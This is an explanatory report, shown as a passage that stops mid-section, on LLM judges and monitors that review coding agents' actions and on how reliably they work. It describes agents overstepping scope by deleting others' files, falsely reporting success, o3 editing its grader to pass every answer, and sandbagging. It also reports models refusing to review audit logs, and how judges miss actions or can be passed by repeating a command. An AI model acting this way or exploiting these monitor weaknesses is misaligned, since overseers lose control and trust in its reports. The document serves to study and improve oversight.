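In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request does not mention owners. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the judge approves. Telling the judge who owns the files would not settle whether the deletion is allowed, because nothing in the request makes ownership relevant.

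For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent broke appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence with the missing rule to each request. One such sentence allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and to a component called auth. The judges reviewed the same recorded actions again:

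| Product | Missed, original request | Missed, rule stated | Falsely blocked, original request | Falsely blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex covers two runs. With only the first run counted for Codex, stating the rule eliminated 95 of the 121 misses. False blocks also fell, so the judges were not just blocking more of everything, although Codex's drop in false blocks could be due to chance.

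Whether to count the original approvals as the judge's errors depends on what the miss rate is used for. An operator who wants to know how often a colleague will lose files should count them, because the files are lost regardless of what the judge could have known. They are less useful for comparing judges, because no judge can distinguish a permitted deletion from a forbidden one if the two look identical in the evidence. A judge can only reduce these misses by blocking more deletions of both kinds.

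Arguably, a judge should not approve a deletion when the scope is unclear, and Claude Code bans deleting lasting resources that the user did not name. By that standard, many of the approvals were errors even though the answer key's rule was hidden. But a judge that applied the ban strictly would also block deletions that the user wanted and had described just as vaguely. Claude Code's judge already blocked 37% of authorised actions.

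Asking the user would resolve the doubt. Yang and colleagues recommend this but did not measure how often an agent would need to ask. If it has to ask several times an hour, users may start approving requests without reading them, as they do with permission prompts.

### Mistakes that remain when the rule is clear

Even with the rule stated, Codex's reviewer approved some actions after giving them a low authorisation rating. In the second such run, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. A more perceptive model would not fix this, because the reviewer had already identified the actions as unauthorised. The product would need to give the authorisation rating more weight.

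Judges also missed out-of-scope actions because they never received the relevant evidence. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. Qwen Code, like Claude Code, withholds tool results from its judge. Under the common procedure, with the rule stated, the nine models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Across all tasks, adding the results reduced misses from 9% to 2%, so withholding them to protect the judge from planted instructions leads to more misses. Tool results did little to help judges catch out-of-scope actions until the judges had a rule to apply to them.

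Claude Code's judge also wrongly blocked the agent eight times when the rule was stated, across the recorded actions and new runs of the tasks. Three of these blocks stopped the agent from deleting branches on the server that it was allowed to delete.

Stating the rule helped the agents more than it helped the judges. In 384 new runs, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which often left tasks unfinished for other reasons. These gains are probably larger than an operator would see in practice, because Yang and colleagues took the rules from the answer key, so the rules were complete and correct. They did not test partial or mistaken rules.

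### AmPermBench, the earlier stress test

The 128 tasks come from AmPermBench, a benchmark that Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used to test Claude Code's auto mode in April 2026. The requests make the user's goal clear but leave the exact targets, the extent of the change or the level of risk vague. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unacceptable actions, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 87%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts:

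| | Unacceptable actions | Acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Allowed | 115 | 89 |

The judge blocked 22 of 111 acceptable actions, a false-block rate of 19.8%. Of the 49 actions it blocked in total, 27 (55%) were unacceptable. Blocking 49 actions at random would have been about as precise, because 56% of all the actions were unacceptable.

The 81% figure covers the whole product, including actions that the judge never reviewed. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode approves without consulting the judge. The judge reviewed the other 160, missing 70.3% of the unacceptable ones and blocking 31.9% of the acceptable ones. These rates and the counts above imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the judge.

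Many of the misses occurred because the command-line tool the agent expected was unavailable, so the agent edited a file to get the same result. A better judge could not have caught these edits unless the operator also sent them for review. In the tasks about deleting leftover files, the overall miss rate reached 92.9%.

Yang and colleagues counted only actions that reached a judge, so their 54% for Claude Code should be compared with 70.3%, not 81%. The 54% is based on just 24 out-of-scope actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 72%. The difference could be due to chance or to changes in the product between April and November. The labels also differ, because Ji and colleagues relied on a Claude model with human checks, while Yang and colleagues compared each action with a fixed set of permitted objects.

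The errors suggest that auto mode reacted to how dangerous a command looked. According to Machine Heart, it missed 94.4% of unacceptable actions when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it covered everything under a ticket. A command that deletes one branch looks limited, even if it is the wrong branch. False blocks rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones.

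### Plainly dangerous commands

Judges do much better when the danger is visible in the command. In the August 2026 study that planted one dangerous command in each tester's session, Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode's judge. The judge blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), while the testers refused 143. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. Testers became less careful as sessions grew longer, but the judge's performance stayed the same.

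Together, the testers and the judge stopped 943 commands, or 90%. Under these conditions, adding a person alongside the judge would have made almost no difference, though an attentive engineer who knows the system would probably help more.

The study contained only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the judge blocks safe ones. A judge that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The judge also allowed 116 commands that Anthropic had chosen because they were clearly dangerous, so it can miss even easy cases.

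Published results for Claude Code's judge vary widely with the kind of case:

| Test | Why the action was unacceptable | Missed | Falsely blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions at Anthropic | The agent went beyond an employee's request | 17% | 0.4% |
| Commands planted in testers' sessions | The command was plainly dangerous | 11% | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues, reviewed actions only | It crossed a limit that the request left vague | 70% | 32% |
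| Yang and colleagues, original requests | It crossed a limit that the request left vague | 42–67% | 37–42% |
| Yang and colleagues, rule stated | It crossed a limit stated in the request | 8% | 2% |

Anthropic changed the judge's model and instructions between some of these tests, which may explain part of the variation. But the same judge reviewed the same actions in the last two rows, and in the direct comparison its miss rate fell from 67% to 8% when the request included the rule.

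The false-block rates differ for a similar reason. The 0.4% comes from Anthropic's ordinary internal traffic, where most actions are routine and clearly acceptable, while AmPermBench has many acceptable actions that closely resemble unacceptable ones. Operators whose users write precise requests for everyday coding can expect results nearer the first row of the table, and those whose agents maintain shared systems on vague instructions can expect results nearer the middle.

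### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged manual approval sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

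These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe.

Users also chose their own mode, and they may prefer manual approval on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. This alone could produce a gap. The grader was itself an LLM judge that had to decide what the user had asked for, which is where auto mode's judge made most of its mistakes. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but the tester study is better evidence because people and the judge reviewed the same commands.

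### False claims of success

Judges that read a whole trajectory can consider everything the agent did, but the agent's description of its work can mislead them. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success, in which an agent reports completing a task that it has not completed. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through, but the database has no record of it.

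Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the database. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a false claim of success.

Advani had five models judge a sample of about 300 runs under several sets of instructions. The highest AUROC for separating false successes from real ones was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the record left out the agent's closing message. With the full record, it scored 0.58, and adding a complete description of the correct outcome raised this only to 0.63.

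The judges gave too much weight to confident language, rating runs as more complete if the agent used words such as "successfully", regardless of what the database showed. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's messages from auto mode's judge. But the five models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all well behind the best models of late 2026, so current judges may do better.

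A simple classifier did better than any of the judges. It learned from labelled runs which words and pairs of words tend to accompany false success, and reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.67. An operator would therefore need labelled examples from their own agents.

Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This overstates the difference, because the two methods were working with very different base rates. The base rate follows from the other figures:

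base rate = share flagged × precision / recall

The implied share of runs that are false successes (flag rate × precision / recall) is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or about 7%, for the classifier, and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or about 45%, for the judge. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of runs can find at most 22% of them. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the base rate, and it still favours the classifier.

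On a second benchmark, AppWorld, the judges' best AUROC was only 0.54, but this is weak evidence about their accuracy. Every run had failed, and the runs differed only in whether the agent admitted it. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed the task, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" with full confidence every time and had an AUROC of 0.5.

False success is less common in everyday coding than in these test sets. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe overselling in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it could not get to work. If Advani's classifier kept the same error rates at a base rate of 2%, its precision would fall from 50% to about 21%.

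### Cheating and honest failure

A judge may also have to decide whether an agent cheated or simply failed. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent matched orders with delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders it had marked complete. The agent could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the count or marking orders complete without evidence.

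Kezendirane replayed every run to establish what the agent had done, and recalculated the score with any manipulation undone. In 60 runs by a small Llama model, there were 14 attempts at cheating and 35 honest failures. The results below are for judges that received the full log and a list of the changes the agent had made:

| Judge | Cheating attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
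|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told which two actions count as cheating | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for any unearned rise in the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to look for any unearned rise in the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

New instructions for the small Llama judge reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Gemini, a more capable model, raised few false alarms under both sets of instructions. Its AUROC for separating cheating from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.66 to 0.93) because there were so few cheating attempts. The fixed rules caught every attempt because they use the same definitions of cheating as the labels.

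Kezendirane then tried a form of cheating that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned. In 25 scripted runs, the agent raised its score by adding and completing orders that nobody had asked for. Neither the rules nor Gemini caught any of these runs, although Gemini usually described the extra work correctly. It did not recognise this work as cheating even when its instructions defined cheating as any action that raised the score without real progress.

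Working from the log alone, the Llama judge flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 similar honest ones. But it gave the wrong reason every time, that the agent had removed orders when the agent had added them. A reviewer who checked the stated reason would probably have dismissed each flag as a false alarm. When the judge also received the list of changes, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs as well.

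### Auditing logs in bulk

Other tests of whole-trajectory judges have produced much better results. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a collection of agent logs that people had checked for reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had several newer models review these logs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best model caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

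Some of these cases were easy to recognise. In one, OpenAI's o3 model edited the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass, and wrote in its reasoning that this would give it a perfect score. All the auditors caught it. In AmPermBench, by contrast, the evidence often did not include the rule the agent had broken. The sandbagging cases were somewhat artificial, because researchers typically produced them by instructing a model to underperform and then removing the instruction from its reasoning.

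Hall and Thompson wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 among other models, but these two refused to review the logs. A refusal leaves a log unreviewed in an audit, and it can stop the agent's work if the model is a blocking judge. An operator should therefore check how often a model refuses before using it for either purpose.

False alarms remain a problem when misconduct is rare. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. A judge with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce this ratio if about 3.3% of logs contained misconduct. If 0.1% did, its precision would be about 2%.

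Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are poorly suited to catching nearly every case but very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. Such an estimate is possible because an operator who knows the auditor's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If an auditor with a recall of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 8% of logs, the estimated share with misconduct is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05), or 3.2%. The estimate does not show which flagged logs contain misconduct, and it is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate is really 6% on the operator's own logs, the estimate falls to 2.2%.

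AI auditors can also be biased towards the agent they review. METR investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of agents took part. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and relied on AI models to read them. Hall and Thompson quote their warning that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it. This resembles the trust in confident language that Advani found in older models.

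Judges also tend to miss more when someone deliberately tries to mislead them. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested people and models on 22 records of research, with 33 ways in which the work had been sabotaged. Of the three leading models compared with people, Claude Fable 5.1 was best at identifying the sabotage, scoring 37.1% with half credit for partial answers. Human auditors scored 21.9%, even with help from AI. The AUROC of their suspicion ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.73 for Fable 5.1 and 0.74 for GPT-6 Astra.

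## Random error and bias in a judge's verdicts

In three runs on the same 24 out-of-scope actions from Yang and colleagues, Claude Code's judge missed 13, 10 and 16. Differences like these are random error. A judge can also be biased, meaning its errors tend to go in the same direction. Running the judge again reveals random error but not bias, because a biased judge may give the same wrong verdict every time.

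### Different verdicts on the same evidence

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, and the software picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the token's score and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a judge answers "block" 60% of the time and "allow" 40% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "block" approaches 100%.

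Setting a judge's temperature to zero reduces random error but does not eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often repeated verdicts differed for two small OpenAI models. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges compare the same pairs of answers ten times, with the temperature at zero and the model version fixed. Two runs disagreed on 0.13% to 9.7% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the test. The disagreements were concentrated in close calls. On the comparisons where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict varied across the ten runs, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

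Ayyagari suspects the cause is how cloud services run the models, but did not test this. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. That order can depend on which other customers' requests the hardware is processing at the same moment. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the judge's reasoning then follows from that token.

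Judges of agents show similar variation. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave five judges a safety policy and records of agents' behaviour, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. Between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdict pairs disagreed across identical runs at temperature zero. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), each of three judges gave the same safety verdict in all three runs on 94.0% to 98.8% of cases.

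These averages are low because most cases are clear. Verdicts on borderline actions vary more, so an agent may get a blocked command through by repeating it. An operator could prevent this by storing the first verdict and reusing it whenever the agent proposes the same action.

### The wording of the policy

A judge's verdict should depend on what the policy means, not on how somebody phrased it. To test this, Weng and colleagues rewrote a policy without changing its meaning, and three people checked each rewrite for changes to the bans, the exceptions or the default verdict. They then counted how many more verdicts changed than in identical reruns:

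| Judge | Changed in identical reruns | Extra changes, exceptions moved to the front | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Most of GPT-5.4 mini's verdict changes were random, but without the reruns it would have looked very sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five models, was at least as consistent after a rewrite as in an identical rerun. Irrelevant additions to the policy, such as a version number, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the smaller models' verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of these changes were probably random too.

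The judges did respond to real changes in meaning. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges responded much less in a test on medical conversations. When the researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion, the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases with a Gemma model and 32.2% with a Llama model. But a small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites.

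Whether a judge explains its score before or after giving it can also matter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) rewrote the instructions of a judge that scored code from 1 to 5. Four rounds of rewriting did not improve its agreement with the reference scores. Wahi then had the judge write its explanation before the score instead of after it, and exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, perhaps because a judge that scores first then writes an explanation to fit the score. The gain was only five of 54 codebases, so it could be partly luck. If the effect is real, it favours the second stage of Claude Code's judge over the first.

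### Order, length and tone

Researchers named most of the well-known biases in 2023, using models that are long out of date. One is position bias, a preference for answers in one position, either first or second. Researchers test for it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge then chooses the first position half the time.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran this test on 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from an even split, while Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, scoring 0.992 out of 1, even though many of its verdicts depended on the order of the answers.

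Position bias matters when a judge compares two things. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained agents with a judge that picks the safer of two trajectories, and randomised the order so that neither position had a consistent advantage. A blocking judge reviews one proposed action, so this bias does not arise, but the order of the clauses in its policy can still affect its verdict, as Weng and colleagues found.

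Length bias is also mainly a problem for comparisons, and it now appears to be small. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They used only one set of instructions, so the bias could be larger with others.

Tone can affect a judge's yes/no verdict. Researchers test this by changing how a text is framed while keeping its content the same. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), one such change reversed 19.9% of one judge's safety verdicts but only 0.4% to 3.5% of other judges' verdicts. Instructions to grade only the content reduced the 19.9% to 1.7%.

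Polished work, like a confident tone, can inflate a judge's score. One of the programs in Wahi's study never released the memory it used, so it would have crashed under sustained load. The judge praised its conventional style and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1.

### Preference for its own model's work

A judge that rates its own model's output highly may be biased, or the output may be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separated these explanations by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a piece of code passes a test. They looked only at outputs that had failed, and compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own model's outputs with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

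On coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of other models. Both rates were small, since 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. The ratio for the other eleven judges ranged from 0.8 to 6. On a test of following instructions, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers. One possible explanation for the coding results is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code misunderstands it again when judging the result.

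*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that medical LLM judges all ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, and that removing the models' names eliminated only about 8% of this bias. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for judges to favour their own model family.

This bias can affect a blocking judge because it appears in yes/no verdicts, although Pombal and colleagues found it stronger in comparisons. Claude Code and Codex both pair an agent with a judge from the same company. None of these studies measured how often such a judge wrongly approves commands from an agent in its own model family.

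The risk is greater if an agent reviews its own action in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions either in the conversation that produced them or in a new one. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed an attacker's planted instructions if it had just written the change in that conversation. In another, the AUROC for telling correct code from incorrect code fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.89 in the original one. Merely telling a model that it had written the action did not have this effect. An operator can therefore avoid the problem by sending each action to the judge in a new conversation.

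### Measuring agreement

If 95% of actions are harmless, a judge that allows everything agrees with human reviewers 95% of the time without catching anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the reviewers each block actions. The judge allows 100% of actions and the reviewers allow 95%, so by chance they would both allow an action 1 × 0.95 = 95% of the time and would never both block one. So pₑ = 0.95, and κ = (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.

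Suppose a second judge has a recall of 80% and a false-block rate of 2%. Out of 1,000 actions, it correctly blocks 40 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly blocks 19 of the 950 harmless ones. Its agreement is 97.1%, barely higher than in the previous example, but its kappa is 0.72.

Kappa also depends on the base rate. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, the same judge has a kappa of 0.07. For a blocking judge, it is clearer to report recall and the false-block rate separately, with the number of cases used to calculate each.

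Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement on MT-Bench, a popular test of judges, was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, had 85% agreement but a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but that would give Gemini a kappa of 0.77. Part of the gap probably arises because their agreement figure leaves out ties. Performance on one test was also a poor predictor of performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th of 21 on JudgeBench, which uses questions with objectively correct answers.

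### When the human labels are wrong

All these measures depend on the labels being correct. In ASSEBench, one of the collections Weng and colleagues used, each trajectory has a strict and a lenient human label. The two labels conflict in about 10% of cases, and in those cases a judge's verdict cannot match both.

Simple mistakes also occur. Wahi describes a program that imported reviewers' decisions about contracts and marked a clause as acceptable whenever a certain phrase was missing, even if the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. An agent that correctly noticed missing tax clauses was therefore marked wrong. An automatic optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions to improve its score.

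Labelling errors distort a judge's measured recall most when harmful actions are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, and reviewers label all of these correctly but mislabel 1% of the harmless ones. They will label 1,099 actions as harmful. A perfect judge would block only the 100 harmful ones, so its measured recall would be about 9%.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used two methods to check a judge's findings on "corrupt success", in which a customer-service agent reaches the right result but breaks a rule on the way, for example by inventing a policy. Their judge, GPT-5, found violations in 27% to 78% of apparently successful runs, depending on the agent and the type of task.

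When the judge reported an unnecessary or forbidden action, a program compared the agent's actions with the list of actions the task required. It found an extra action in 60 of the 67 cases reported as unnecessary and 155 of the 171 reported as forbidden, or about 90% of each. For other kinds of error, people checked a random sample of 150 findings and confirmed 134 (89%). The automatic comparison is inexpensive to run and does not rely on another model's opinion, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some task lists leave out legitimate actions. People can also check errors in what the agent said, for which there is no such list.

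Both methods start from violations that the judge reported, so they estimate its precision but not its recall. Finding misses requires checking runs that the judge passed, which takes far more work when misses are rare. If one passed run in a thousand contains a violation, a random sample of 150 has an 86% chance of containing none.

### Correcting the flag rate

The correction for AI auditors' error rates also works for a blocking judge. Statisticians usually write it in terms of specificity, the share of acceptable actions that the judge allows, or one minus the false-block rate. The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the share of actions that a judge denies:

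observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

This is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

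Suppose a judge flags 0.5% of actions and has Anthropic's March 2026 error rates for Claude Code, a recall of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.996. The estimated true rate is (0.005 + 0.996 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.996 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.826, or about 0.12%. About four in five flags are therefore false. But a small error in specificity completely changes the estimate:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
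| 0.994 | −0.12%, which is impossible |
| 0.995 | 0 |
| 0.996 | 0.12% |
| 0.997 | 0.24% |
| 0.998 | 0.36% |

Recall matters much less. Anywhere between 0.70 and 0.91, the estimate stays between 0.11% and 0.14%.

Measuring specificity precisely enough takes a very large number of labelled actions. If a judge wrongly blocks 40 of 10,000 acceptable actions, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 0.9946 to 0.9971. The estimated true rate could then be anywhere from zero to 0.25%. Narrowing the specificity interval to ±0.0002 would take about 380,000 labelled acceptable actions.

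The correction is much more stable when bad cases are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-ons for agents, and its classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons. Correcting for the classifier's recall of 82.5% and specificity of 94.2% gives a rate of 26.5%. Lowering the specificity by one percentage point would only change this to 25.5%.

The formula also fails if the judge can barely distinguish good actions from bad ones, because recall + specificity − 1 is then close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of live customer transactions that caught about a fifth of known types of fault and flagged nothing in one dataset. A flag rate of zero from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true rate. Finally, the correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the test and in live use. They may not be, since Claude Code's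 judge missed far fewer actions when requests stated the rule.

### Repeated votes and panels of judges

Majority voting among judges reduces errors if the judges err independently. If three judges each miss 17% of unacceptable actions independently, the majority misses 7.7% of them (3 × 0.17² × 0.83 + 0.17³). If all three always miss the same actions, the majority also misses 17%.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict only reduces random error. It makes the judge's most common verdict more likely, even when that verdict is wrong. If a judge wrongly allows a particular action on 70% of runs, a majority of three runs will allow it 78% of the time.

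Using a panel of different models as judges reduces some errors. Weng and colleagues found that when a policy was rewritten, different judges changed their verdicts on mostly different cases, so a panel should be less sensitive to wording. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced the judges' preference for their own family but did not eliminate it.

Different models also share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on 1,000 text-classification questions. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The paper estimates how many independent judges the panel was worth:

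effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which was 0.39. Nine judges were therefore equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

Judges also share errors when a request leaves out the rule they need, because every judge on the panel lacks it.

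### Confidence as a probability

An operator might block an action automatically if the judge is 95% confident and ask a person otherwise. This works as intended only if the judge's confidence is calibrated, meaning that verdicts stated with 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time.

Judges are usually overconfident. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge estimated the probability that the first of two answers was better. Its estimates between 60% and 80% averaged 69%, but the first answer was better in only 46% of those cases. Its estimates above 80% averaged 88%, and the first answer was better in 76% of those cases. The probabilities that the judge assigned to its answer tokens were less accurate than its stated estimates, with an average error of 27 percentage points rather than 12.

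Stated confidence is also coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models mostly state values between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, which leaves an operator only a few useful thresholds. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) obtained better-calibrated estimates from a small classifier that takes the judge's internal activity as input, but commercial services generally do not provide access to that activity.

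Good calibration is not enough either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but this confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The judge that allows everything would be calibrated if it always stated 95% confidence.

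An operator can recalibrate a judge by checking, on labelled cases, how often actions given each stated probability are in fact unacceptable. The result depends on the base rate of unacceptable actions in those cases. Suppose half the actions in a test set are unacceptable, and 90% of the actions the judge rates "90% likely to be unacceptable" really are. The rating then multiplies the odds that an action is unacceptable by nine. If one action in a thousand is unacceptable in live use, the same rating raises the odds from 1:999 to 9:999, so an action that receives it has only a 0.9% chance of being unacceptable.

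## How judges change when their model or prompt changes

Judge drift is a change in the verdicts a judge gives on the same evidence after its model, prompt or settings change. The operator can cause it, for example by adding a rule to the policy. The model's provider can also cause it by replacing a hosted model under the same name, and the operator may not know this has happened.

### Severity, order and lost distinctions

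Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge's score with a simple formula:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of a case on several criteria, such as how destructive a command is and how clearly the user authorised it. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b is the judge's overall severity, and g converts the total into a score. A new model or prompt can change b, w or g, and each change affects the scores differently.

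Suppose a judge gives each action a risk score from 0 to 10, and the operator blocks any action that scores 6 or more. The last three columns show what could happen after an update:

| Action | Old judge | Lower severity | Different order | Lost distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the branches on the server | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Delete a merged branch on the user's machine | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
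| Push new work to a branch | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Delete unnamed branches on the server | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Upload passwords to an outside address | 9 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

If the judge becomes more lenient, the server deletion scores 5 and goes ahead, but lowering the threshold to 4 restores all the old verdicts. If the judge ranks the actions in a different order, the operator can't block the server deletion without also blocking two harmless actions that now score higher. If the judge no longer distinguishes between the actions, any threshold blocks all of them or allows all of them.

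A judge that answers only "allow" or "block" has no score to inspect, but the verdicts that change can still show how the judge has changed. If it has only become stricter or more lenient, they all change in the same direction, apart from random error. If it now ranks cases in a different order, some change from "allow" to "block" and others from "block" to "allow". A judge that can no longer tell cases apart is easy to overlook in everyday traffic, because if it now allows everything, only cases that should be blocked would reveal the problem.

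### How far severity moves between versions

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, which means fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The twelve models included five pairs of older and newer versions:

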